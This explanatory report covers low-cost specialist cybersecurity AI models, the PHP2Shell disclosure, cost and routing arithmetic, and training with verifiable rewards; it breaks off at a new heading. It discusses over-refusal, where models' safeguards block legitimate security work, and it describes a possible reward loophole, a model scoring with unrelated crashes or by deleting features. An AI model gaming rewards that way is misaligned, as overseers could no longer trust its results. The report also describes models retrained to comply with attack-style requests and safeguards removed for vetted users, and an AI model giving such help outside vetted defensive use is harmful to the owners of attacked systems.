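# Low-cost specialist AI models for cybersecurity: why they are built, whom they help, and how their release is decided

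## What are specialist cybersecurity models, and why are they called dual-use?

On 21 July 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a low-cost AI model for finding and fixing flaws in software, and limited access to governments and trusted partners. It is one of several specialist cybersecurity models that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI introduced that year. To make such a model, a developer takes a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, and trains it further for security work.

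*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) attributes the limit on access to "the dual-use nature of this technology", meaning that it is useful for both protection and attack. A model that can find a security hole in a web browser can help the browser's maker close it or help an attacker get in. Google hoped to give vetted defenders a head start, which is the time they have an ability before attackers have it too. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* pointed out that Google published no criteria for selecting these defenders, no price and no date for a general release.

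Low cost makes the dual-use problem worse. If a model were cheap enough for a hospital to check all its software every week, a criminal could also afford to use it to check the same software.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. In October 2026, a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, caused alarm around the world. It is listed as CVE-2026-109618 in the public register of known vulnerabilities, and the press called it and a related flaw PHP2Shell. The fullest history is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), by The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of the language's developers.

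The flaw was discovered in two stages. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, and a developer fixing one of the problems it reported noticed signs of another. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave incomplete internal data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit this, but nobody found a way. The team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking something else, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure".

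The second stage took less than two weeks. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began its own audit, as part of an OpenAI programme that pays researchers and gives them AI models to help open-source projects. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that the old fault let an outsider take control. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to reach it on 24 August. Security people call a vulnerability a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not yet know about it. This fault is hard to classify because PHP's maintainers had known about it for two years but had not known that an attacker could use it to take control.

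A finding needs evidence, usually a proof of concept. This is an input that shows a vulnerability is real, for instance by crashing the program, without being a full attack. PHP's maintainers have come to depend on such evidence because AI-assisted research has greatly increased the number of reports they receive. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and had to examine and dismiss more than 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier one or could not be reproduced. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team reaches a verdict.

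An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how Calif's team built working exploits for PHP2Shell with the help of AI. The first flaw let a person with no account run their own code on a common type of PHP server left at its default settings. Running code on a server this way is known as remote code execution, or RCE. The exploit got the flaw repaired, even though writing exploits sounds like attackers' work. The flaw had waited since 2024, and it now became the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation.

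Up to this point, a criminal would have done the same things in the same order. A criminal would then have kept quiet, whereas Calif and OpenAI told the maintainers in private. The two sides of such a report normally agree on a date for making it public, but they have few tools for doing so. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that the private reporting channel on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, has no field for a disclosure date, so people have to arrange one themselves. In the PHP2Shell case, the largest web hosts were also told privately and were to get the fix before everyone else.

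The details of the two flaws stayed secret for ten weeks. On 20 October, two days before the fix was due, the flaws' register numbers began to circulate online, and PHP's developers moved the release to 21 October. Amazon recorded an attempt at exploitation on 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) put that four days ahead of the fix. Whittaker thought that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

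PHP released a patch, a change to the code that removes a vulnerability, but the fix was not quite complete. A further release on 19 November repaired seven critical flaws. One of those repairs completed the PHP2Shell fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and nobody can install one centrally for software as widespread as PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had it. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline in the meantime. Arghire saw mass activity against PHP servers begin soon after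 the patch appeared. However, Whittaker found no wave of mass break-ins on 30 October, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports the same. The flaws were hard to exploit, so most of the attempts probably failed, but millions of sites and servers were still unpatched.

Attackers and defenders therefore both discover vulnerabilities, write proofs of concept and develop exploits. Only defenders disclose vulnerabilities and write and install patches, although a published patch also shows attackers where to look. AI has most visibly sped up the steps they have in common, which do not make anyone safer on their own. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) makes this point about vulnerability reports, which, "on their own, do not protect anyone."

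Google's model can also carry out the steps that attack and defence share. Popa and Flynn described how a Google team used 3.5 Flash Cyber on the company's own systems and found several serious vulnerabilities within two hours. The model then wrote an exploit for one of them, which worked every time and got past standard protections. Google presented this as defensive work, and it was, because the team was testing Google's own systems, but the exploit would have been the same if an attacker had used the model to write it.

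### Tokens, fine-tuning and harnesses

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Developers usually charge per million tokens, and they charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) gives Microsoft's list prices for MAI Cyber 2 Flash, its newest security model, as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, compared with $10 and $50 for a larger rival. At those rates, a scan that reads 100 million tokens of code and writes 2 million would cost $11 with the small model and $1,100 with the large one. Microsoft offers the model only inside its own security products, so these prices are mainly useful for comparison.

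Developers make all the specialist models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. This takes much less work than training a model from scratch. Google started from its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Microsoft built its first security model from a model for writing code.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work, runs many calls and checks the results. Microsoft's harness is MDASH, and Google's is CodeMender, which uses 3.5 Flash Cyber to explore many paths through a program and combines the findings into a single report. At first, both companies offered their small security models only with a harness or through a vetting process, so customers get the model and harness together, and published scores often describe the combination.

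### Three kinds of product

The first kind is the lightweight specialist, a small, cheap model fine-tuned for security work. It is built to scan large bodies of code often, including every change that programmers make. Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is an example. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) presented it as a way to get top performance from the harness at half the cost of leading models. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but the model counts as small here because it uses only about 5 billion of them for any one token, which keeps it cheap to run.

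MDASH also passes the hardest tasks to a larger model, which at launch was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Microsoft vice president David Weston put the small model's share of the work at roughly 95% in Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*, while Microsoft's product page, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, gives the share as "up to 90%".

OpenAI instead built permissive specialists, which are full-size models trained to do security work and to refuse less of it. They exist because safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) also block legitimate security work. A professional who breaks into a client's server to test it asks for much the same help as a criminal hacker, and gets the same refusal. By August 2026, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI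 gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and retrained it to comply with security requests that the general model usually refuses. To compare the two, OpenAI wrote a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests. It complied with only 2.0% when the outer filters were removed for approved defenders, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. The test measures willingness to comply and is weak evidence of skill, but willingness is a large part of what this kind of product is for.

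Its users study vulnerabilities in depth, build exploits to check them, or stage mock attacks. They get it through a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users models or functions withheld from the public. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. PHP's maintainers, for example, use its upper tier, Daybreak Red, to check the reports and exploits that people send them.

Anthropic has no separate security model in this sense. It makes general frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and restricts what most customers can do with them in cybersecurity. In September 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with different levels of safeguards, which The Hacker News describes in *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). Customers could use Fable 5.1 for everyday work and to identify vulnerabilities,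 but Anthropic expected to redirect some requests, such as those for exploits, to its Opus models. Mythos 5.1 was available only through trusted-access programmes, for work in security and the life sciences. A general model suits an organisation that wants one system for everything or has a problem too hard for a small model.

The three kinds describe products better than companies, because one company can offer more than one kind. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers a general model with its outer filters off. Google first became known in this field for small models, but it now also gives vetted defenders its large Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

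### Releases in 2026

Announcement dates are more certain than availability dates. Axios expected a preview of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in the week after its July launch, while The Paypers' *Microsoft launches cybersecurity model and agentic platform* gave 3 November. The Paypers also supplies the month of Anthropic's release, and Shao supplies the month for OpenAI's first model. University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026) discussed GPT-5.5-Cyber a month before its full release. Shao and TrustList supply the two November dates, and the rest come from the developers' own announcements, including Doshi and Popa's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026).

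- April: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defence.
- April: OpenAI releases the first of its four cybersecurity models of the year.
- 22 June: OpenAI releases the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, after a preview.
- 21 July: Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.
- 27 July: Microsoft announces MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.
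- 10 August: OpenAI announces GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- 2 September: Google announces Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.
- 5 November: OpenAI announces GPT-6 Cyber.
- 17 November: Microsoft announces MAI Cyber 2 Flash, due in its security products from mid-December.

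## Why build a small model when a larger one is more capable?

Google and Microsoft both give cost as the main reason for their small security models. Most scanned code turns out to be fine, and at a hundredth of the price a company can scan a hundred times as much for the same money. Whether the extra coverage makes up for weaker reasoning depends on which flaws the small model misses and how much work people must do to check its reports.

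### The size of the search

A code path is the sequence of steps a program takes for one input. Each point where the program can go one of two ways can double the number of paths. Twenty such points in a row allow just over a million paths, and 30 allow more than a billion. Many vulnerabilities lie on paths that ordinary use almost never reaches. PHP2Shell, for instance, depended on a request reaching its memory limit at the wrong moment.

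In making Google's case for small models, Popa and Flynn write that finding deep flaws means exploring "an immense execution search space", and that a single expensive call to a very large model can become a bottleneck. (A call is one request to a model and the answer it returns.) Google's CodeMender instead calls 3.5 Flash Cyber many times, which lets it follow far more paths.

This contrast slightly understates what large models can do, because a customer can call a large model many times too. A big program requires this. According to TrustList, MAI Cyber 2 Flash has a context window (the most text it can take in at once) of one million tokens, four times that of MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash. At roughly ten tokens a line, a program of ten million lines is 100 million tokens, so a model with that window needs at least 100 calls to read it once. It is more useful to compare what the same budget buys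 from each model.

Cheap calls also add little to a search in which the number of paths doubles at every choice. A hundred times as many calls would cover every combination of only six or seven more choices. The model therefore still has to pick which paths to follow, and a more capable model should pick better. Google's argument holds only if the small model picks well enough for the extra calls to make up for its lower capability.

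### Repeated tries

Suppose a model finds a given flaw with probability p in one call, and the calls are independent of one another. It then misses the flaw in all of k calls with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one call finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a small model finds a flaw 30% of the time, a large model finds it 50% of the time, and a call to the small model costs a hundredth as much. The success rates are invented, but the price ratio matches Microsoft's list prices. Five calls to the small model all miss with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so at least one finds the flaw about 83% of the time. Together, the five calls cost 5% as much as one call to the large model.

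Repeated calls also help the large model, but the small model can reach the same success rate for much less money. Five calls to the large model find the flaw 97% of the time and cost a hundred times as much as five calls to the small one. The small model needs ten calls to reach 97% because each call is less likely to find the flaw, but those ten calls together cost a tenth as much as one call to the large model.

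One call to the large model costs as much as 100 calls to the small one. If the large model succeeds half the time, the small model could match it for the same money with a success rate of just 0.7% per call, assuming the calls are independent. Real calls are not independent, so the small model would need a higher success rate to break even.

### Tries that miss the same flaws

Two calls to the same model on the same code can give different answers because the model chooses its tokens partly by chance. But the model has the same training and the same blind spots in both calls. Popa and Flynn describe this problem in rival products, writing that basic security models "can get stuck in a loop", reporting one issue repeatedly while missing critical ones.

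Suppose instead that each call to the small model has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw in one half of the flaws, and no chance of finding any in the other half. The average is still 30%, but five calls now find 49% of the flaws instead of 83%. Even a thousand calls find no more than 50%, which the large model finds in one call. Any such unevenness means that extra calls find fewer new flaws, so the success rate for a single call is a poor guide to what many calls will find. A harness can reduce the overlap between calls by starting each one in a different part of the program, but it cannot help with a flaw that the model would not recognise from any starting point.

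Google's evidence that its model avoids the loop comes from a test on V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. With the same number of calls each, 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 different confirmed issues, the general Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6, a more expensive Anthropic model, found 36. 3.5 Flash Cyber found ten issues that both other models missed. Google also says 3.5 Flash Cyber kept finding new vulnerabilities as the number of calls rose.

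The models made equal numbers of calls, so the small model's lead did not come from its lower price, and with equal budgets it would presumably have been larger. Much of the benefit was there before the security training, though, because the cheap general model already found 85% as many issues as the security-trained one. Google also ran the test itself, on its own software, and Anthropic had released newer models than Opus 4.6 by then.

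### Sending the hardest tasks to a larger model

Passing the hardest tasks to a larger model, as Microsoft's MDASH does, is known as routing. Suppose the small model takes 90% of the tasks at a hundredth of the price, and every task uses the same number of tokens. Compared with sending everything to the large model, the cost is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

or about 11%. The large model now does a tenth of the tasks but accounts for 92% of the bill. Making the small model cheaper would change almost nothing, since even a free one would leave the cost at 10%. Giving it more of the work would help much more. If it took 95% of the tasks, the cost would fall to about 6%.

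Microsoft reported a much smaller saving for its first version, 50%, which The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model* attributes to the routing. But by simple arithmetic, sending 90% of the tasks to the small model should have saved nearly 90%, so something else must have kept the cost up.

Part of the explanation is the baseline Suleyman and Gallot used, which was the best version of MDASH that Microsoft already offered. That version combined GPT-5.4 with the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and with GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programming. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* gives the "50% of the cost" figure in the same sentence as the new system's lead over Anthropic's Mythos on a benchmark, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Mythos was the system that cost twice as much.

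A cheaper baseline probably isn't enough by itself. If the old mix had sent half of its work to a model at a tenth of GPT-5.4's price, it would have cost 55% as much as using GPT-5.4 alone. A new system at 11% would still have cost 80% less than that mix.

The bigger factor may be that the 90% is a share of tasks, not tokens. Hard tasks probably use far more tokens, because confirming that a simple function is safe may require reading one file, while tracing a subtle flaw may require reading hundreds. If each hard task uses nine times as many tokens as an easy one, the hard 10% of tasks accounts for half of the original bill. Moving all the easy tasks to a nearly free model would then save just under half, about what Microsoft reported.

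The small model may also have cost more than a hundredth as much per task as the large one. If the tasks were equal and the baseline used GPT-5.4 alone, the small model would have had to cost 44% as much per task to explain the whole gap. That seems high for a model that uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, although several tries per task would raise the cost. Suleyman and Gallot don't break down the saving. The most likely explanation is a combination of unequal tasks and an already cheap baseline.

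### Prices and cost per task

Microsoft made a bolder comparison for the next version, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, setting it against OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra. Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, while the small model costs $0.10 and $0.50. TrustList also lists cached input, which is text the provider has already processed for an earlier call, at $1 per million tokens for Astra and $0.01 for the small model. Each of Astra's three prices is exactly 100 times the small model's.

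Caching makes repeated tries even cheaper, because each new call includes much of the same code. For 100,000 tokens of code and a 10,000-token answer, one call to GPT-6 Astra costs $1.50. Five such calls to MAI Cyber 2 Flash cost about $0.04 if the last four read the code from the cache, or 2.6% of the price of the GPT-6 Astra call. Without caching, the five calls would cost 5% of that price.

Microsoft AI reports in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (17 November 2026) that MAI Cyber 2 Flash "beats GPT-6 Astra's quality" on a vulnerability-discovery benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. If this holds beyond the benchmark, the small model is at least as capable as the larger one at finding vulnerabilities, and there is less need to send such tasks to a larger model.

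The cost per task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. If the small model's price per token is a hundredth of the large one's, a cost per task just under 2% of the large model's would mean that the small model used nearly twice as many tokens. That would fit TrustList's statement that the larger rival ran on half the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. A small model can also be trained to use fewer tokens. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash*, the company trained a small coding model to match the length of its answers to the difficulty of the task, and the model solved harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens.

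None of these figures shows what a customer would pay. TrustList points out that Microsoft calculated the cost of an offline evaluation. Microsoft does not sell MAI Cyber 2 Flash by the token, so its list price is also untested in the market.

There are still good reasons to think that small models are cheap to run. Microsoft's first version uses few parameters per token and, according to Microsoft AI, runs on H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022 that many data centres already have. Trying a small model several times would also make sense if the price gap were much smaller. If the small model cost a tenth as much as the large one, five small calls would cost half as much as one large call, and in the first example they would find the flaw 83% of the time, against 50% for the large call.

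### Other reasons to build one

A low price lets companies scan their code more often. A large company may make thousands of commits, or recorded code changes, a day. Popa and Flynn recommend 3.5 Flash Cyber for scanning commits as they come in, and tested it on the system that does this for Chrome. If a company makes 1,000 commits a day and each scan reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000, then at list prices the scans would cost $25 a day (about $9,000 a year) with MAI Cyber 2 Flash and $2,500 a day (about $900,000 a year) with GPT-6 Astra.

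Speed matters here too, because programmers may have to wait for the result before they can release a change. If they catch a flaw at this stage, nobody has to disclose it privately or persuade millions of server owners to install a patch. Suleyman and Gallot call the older habit of scanning occasionally and patching eventually "obsolete". Checking changes before release calls for a small model more clearly than the other motives do, since a company could act on those by building a large one.

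Another reason for a company to build its own model is that other companies' models may refuse security work. When Google tested models on Chrome's commits, it left out rival versions newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because their safeguards made them refuse the task. A company that runs its daily scans on another company's model therefore risks having them refused after an update. Using its own model removes that risk, but so does using a permissive full-size specialist like the one OpenAI sells.

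Microsoft also wants to buy less from other AI companies. Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, Project Perception* describes the release as part of an effort to depend less on expensive frontier models. OpenAI, which supplies the large model in MDASH, also competes with Microsoft through its security programme, Daybreak, giving Microsoft another reason to want an alternative. Routing reduces this dependence less than the share of tasks suggests. In the 90% example, Microsoft's model handles nine tenths of the tasks, but most of the remaining spending still goes to the large model.

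Microsoft has also tried this outside security. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a keynote, describes a model tuned for Excel that performed comparably to GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times as efficient. A model tuned on tasks from the consultancy McKinsey did better than GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost. In the November release, Microsoft AI put its new coding model at 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and at 96% of the quality of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. The security model's 2% is the lowest of these cost figures.

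The security market is also attractive. ITPro's *It delivers world-class performance at 50 percent of the cost* describes a rush of AI companies into it after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and Axios reports that security vendors are releasing more specialised models as AI-driven attacks increase. Microsoft says it has 1.6 million security customers. The same day it announced the small model, it launched Perception, a set of AI agents for other security work, and said they would soon use the model too. Constellation Research concluded that Microsoft was "essentially pitching a new cybersecurity stack". A cheaper model lets a company with that plan charge customers less or make more profit on each scan.

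### The cost of false alarms

Suleyman and Gallot, who are selling a cheap model, write that "token cost is now the real constraint for defenders". The experience of PHP's maintainers points to a different constraint, the attention of people who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. For every vulnerability the maintainers published, they had to dismiss more than six other reports.

Repeated tries can make this worse, because the formula also applies to mistakes. If a model raises a false alarm on 10% of clean code samples in one call, five independent calls will raise at least one false alarm on 41% of them.

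Suppose a program has 1,000 pieces of 100,000 tokens each, and ten of them contain a flaw. A company scans each piece once with the large model or five times with the small one, at the list prices and success rates already used. Both models raise false alarms on 10% of calls, and each false alarm takes a person an hour to dismiss, which costs $100. All of these numbers except the list prices are invented.

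| | Large model, one call | Small model, five calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 5 | 8.3 |
| False alarms | 99 | 405 |
| Cost of the model | $1,500 | $39 |
| Cost of dismissing false alarms | $9,900 | $40,500 |
| Total cost per flaw found | about $2,300 | about $4,900 |

The small model saves almost $1,500 in tokens but adds more than $30,000 in labour. It finds more flaws than the large model, but each costs twice as much. If an automatic check discarded 95% of the false alarms before anyone saw them, for instance by requiring a working proof of concept, the cost per flaw would fall to about $250 for the small model and about $400 for the large one.

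The example exaggerates in one respect, since a model that repeats its discoveries probably repeats its mistakes too, and duplicates are easy to merge. It also leaves out the cost of the automatic check. But how the two models rank depends far more on the quality of the checking than on the price of tokens. Google and Microsoft therefore have a good reason to sell their small models with a harness that validates findings, because without one, a cheap model could easily cost its users more than an expensive model would.

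### Flaws that the small model misses

Routing has its own weakness, because the harness must recognise that a task is hard before passing it to the large model. This is fairly easy when the task is to write a patch, because the harness can test the patch and hand the job to the large model if it fails. It is much harder when the task is to search for flaws, because a small model returns the same answer when it misses a flaw as when the code is clean. The only remedy is to send some apparently clean code to the large model as well, and each extra piece reduces the saving.

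Low prices also matter less to someone studying one component deeply. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan describes finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel's network file-sharing code with OpenAI's general model o3, using ordinary API calls without a harness or tools. Heelan had already been auditing that component and knew where to look. A small specialist is most useful to people who lack that knowledge and have to cover everything.

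### Google's addition of a large model

On 30 September 2026, ten weeks after making its case for small models, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, a general frontier model. Cyber defenders got it first, as Riley reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026). They got it through Fairwind, a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners that Flynn had introduced on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

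These defenders use Argon without its cyber guardrails. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google credits the model with finding a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Zorz (2026) noted in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that developers, businesses and consumers were to get Argon later. Raluca Ada Popa, who co-wrote the July argument for small models, also co-wrote Google's page on Argon's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

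Google may have added a second large model within a month. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that on 28 October Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon, a frontier model for trusted defenders. The site's staff write with the help of AI, so the report needs better confirmation.

Argon is a general model that Google would have built anyway, and giving it to defenders first is a way of releasing it carefully. Google had also released a new small model, 3.8 Flash Cyber, only four weeks earlier, so Argon's launch was not an admission that small models had failed. But the launch does weaken the suggestion that a small model is a full alternative to a large one, since Google now offers vetted defenders both.

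The hospital flaw shows why they might want both large and small models. Scanning 100 million tokens costs $1,100 at GPT-6 Astra's list prices. For software that hospitals around the world depend on, that is a small price for a better chance of finding a critical flaw, and the maker could afford it before every major release. It becomes a serious expense when a company wants to repeat the scan every day or run it on thousands of less important programs, and small models make the most sense for that work.

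## How are small security models trained and put to work?

Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash eight weeks after MAI-Code-1-Flash, the coding model it was built on. Most of the training had already been done for the coding model. A model that can navigate a large program, run commands and fix ordinary bugs has many of the skills that security work requires. The last stage of training had to teach it to look for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

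### 137 billion parameters, 5 billion at a time

In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token and uses only those with the highest scores. If x is the model's internal representation of a token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, the layer computes

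y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. The name is a little misleading. The division of labour emerges during training and rarely matches a subject that a person would recognise, so there is probably no expert on memory errors or passwords.

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, ignoring the extra computation that long inputs require. A mixture-of-experts model with 5 billion active parameters therefore needs about 10 billion operations per token, about a twenty-seventh of the 274 billion needed by a dense model that uses all 137 billion of its parameters.

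Using only some of the experts for each token saves no memory, however, because the next token may need any of them, so all of them have to be loaded. At one byte per parameter, they take up 137 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two. This makes economic sense for a company that scans code around the clock and can spread the cost of the chips over many requests, but not for somebody with a laptop.

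### From a coding model to a security model

Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) describes the earlier training. Microsoft started with a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1, its general reasoning model, and gave it a light round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. It then trained the model on about 2 million synthetic tasks, starting with simpler ones. In these tasks, the model acted as an agent, choosing its own steps and using tools. Finally, Microsoft used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, in more than 150,000 environments. An environment is a self-contained setting, such as a copy of a software project, where the model can act and see the results.

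Microsoft did this training inside the harness that its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, uses with customers, so the model was trained with the tools it would later use. Microsoft took the same approach to security, designing the specialist model together with MDASH.

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists the security tasks the company added to the model's training: preparing a repository (a project's code and its history), scanning it for vulnerabilities, writing proofs of concept and patching. These are close to the steps of MDASH. Microsoft generated some of the tasks artificially and then applied reinforcement learning in "real-world executable security environments", where the model can run the program it is studying. The summary doesn't include the number of tasks or environments. It puts the total training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, but most of that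 must be the web pages, books and code used to train the earlier models.

In its marketing, Microsoft emphasizes data that its data summary does not list. Suleyman and Gallot call data "our deepest advantage", citing a long record of real exploits and repairs and more than 100 trillion security signals a day. The summary lists public, licensed, crawled and synthetic data, and prompts from individual Copilot users who had not opted out. Microsoft ticked "No" for any other source. The company's history may still have influenced the choice of environments, and it certainly influenced the harness, whose agents draw on past vulnerabilities and their patches. But there is little sign that the security signals were used to train this model.

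Suleyman and Gallot also describe cybersecurity as "a live reinforcement learning loop", in which defenders act, see the outcome and learn from it. According to the summary, Microsoft does not keep training the model on new data while customers use it, so this loop was planned but not part of the first version.

### Google's records of real flaws

Popa and Flynn name two sources that helped Google choose good training examples for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. One is OSV.dev, a Google database of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed open-source programs for over ten years, which means it feeds them huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that cause a crash.

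Flaws that have already been fixed make good exercises because the answer is known. A developer can rebuild the program as it was before the fix, ask the model to find the flaw, and compare the result with the recorded crash and the patch. Popa and Flynn write that these records let Google "move beyond synthetic cybersecurity examples". They also describe models learning to use standard security tools, read millions of lines of code in projects the size of Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome), and work on one problem for hours.

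The 1,507 flaws in CyberGym, the benchmark on which both Google and Microsoft report scores, come from OSS-Fuzz projects. A company that trains on OSS-Fuzz records has to keep the test cases out of its training data, or the model may simply remember them. Microsoft's data summary describes a filter that does this, but Popa and Flynn's post does not mention one.

In the next version, the specialist and public models became harder to tell apart. Doshi and Popa write that Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber have "the same foundational intelligence", and they credit training in cybersecurity with part of the public model's improvement in coding and reasoning. Microsoft had gone from coding to security, while Google reports a benefit in the opposite direction. That is plausible, since finding a subtle flaw and ordinary debugging both require following exactly what a program does across many files.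 But the evidence is only one sentence in a product announcement, which lists security training among "a number of innovations" and does not measure how much it contributed.

If Google is right, the model that anyone can use also received some of the security training. The specialist version has looser safeguards. Doshi and Popa do not say how much of the specialist's skill comes from extra training and how much from refusing fewer requests.

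### Rewards that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a correct solution, but there must be a reliable way to recognise one. This is difficult for an essay, but a computer can test a proof of concept by running it and checking whether the target program crashes.

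In one common version of the method, the model tries the same task several times. If two of eight tries succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below, and training adjusts the model in proportion to these differences. If all eight tries succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore requires tasks the model passes only some of the time, which is a good reason to go from simple tasks to complex ones, as Microsoft did with its coding model.

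Neither company has published its scoring rules, but the tasks lend themselves to fairly obvious ones:

- For a discovery, the proof of concept should crash the flawed version of the program and leave the repaired version running.
- For a patch, the same proof of concept should stop working, and the program should still pass its existing tests.

The second half of each rule closes a loophole. A model could otherwise earn the reward with a crash unrelated to the flaw, which the comparison with the repaired version prevents, or "repair" a program by deleting the feature that contained the flaw, which the tests prevent. Programmers can also make crashes more informative with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which halts a program as soon as it misuses memory, since many such errors would otherwise cause damage without any visible sign.

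This lets a developer produce training tasks in bulk. According to Microsoft's data summary, the company chose synthetic tasks over human labelling for coding because it needed many tasks with answers it could verify.

### What a crash or a test cannot settle

Severity is much harder to score because it depends on whether an outsider can reach the flaw, how people configure the program and how many of them run it. PHP's maintainers could not have used an automatic check in 2024 to find out how serious PHP2Shell was, because nobody had yet built an exploit for it.

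It is also hard to tell whether a patch is complete. If the proof of concept no longer works and the tests pass, the patch has closed one route to the fault without breaking any behavior the tests cover. It may still be incomplete, as the first fix for PHP2Shell was. A model trained only on these checks is not rewarded for finding a second route to the same fault.

Some flaws never cause a crash, such as a website letting one customer open another's invoices. A checker can only detect this flaw if it has the rules for who may see which pages. Checkable rewards therefore make training focus more on memory-handling errors, which are common in C and C++ programs. All of CyberGym's tasks are in those two languages, which is partly why Google built a separate internal benchmark covering 20 languages.

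Developers can use another model, called a reward model, to score some aspects of an answer that no test covers. Microsoft trained one using Copilot prompts. But a reward model can make the same mistakes as the model it scores, and training then reinforces them.

### Recipes that other developers have published

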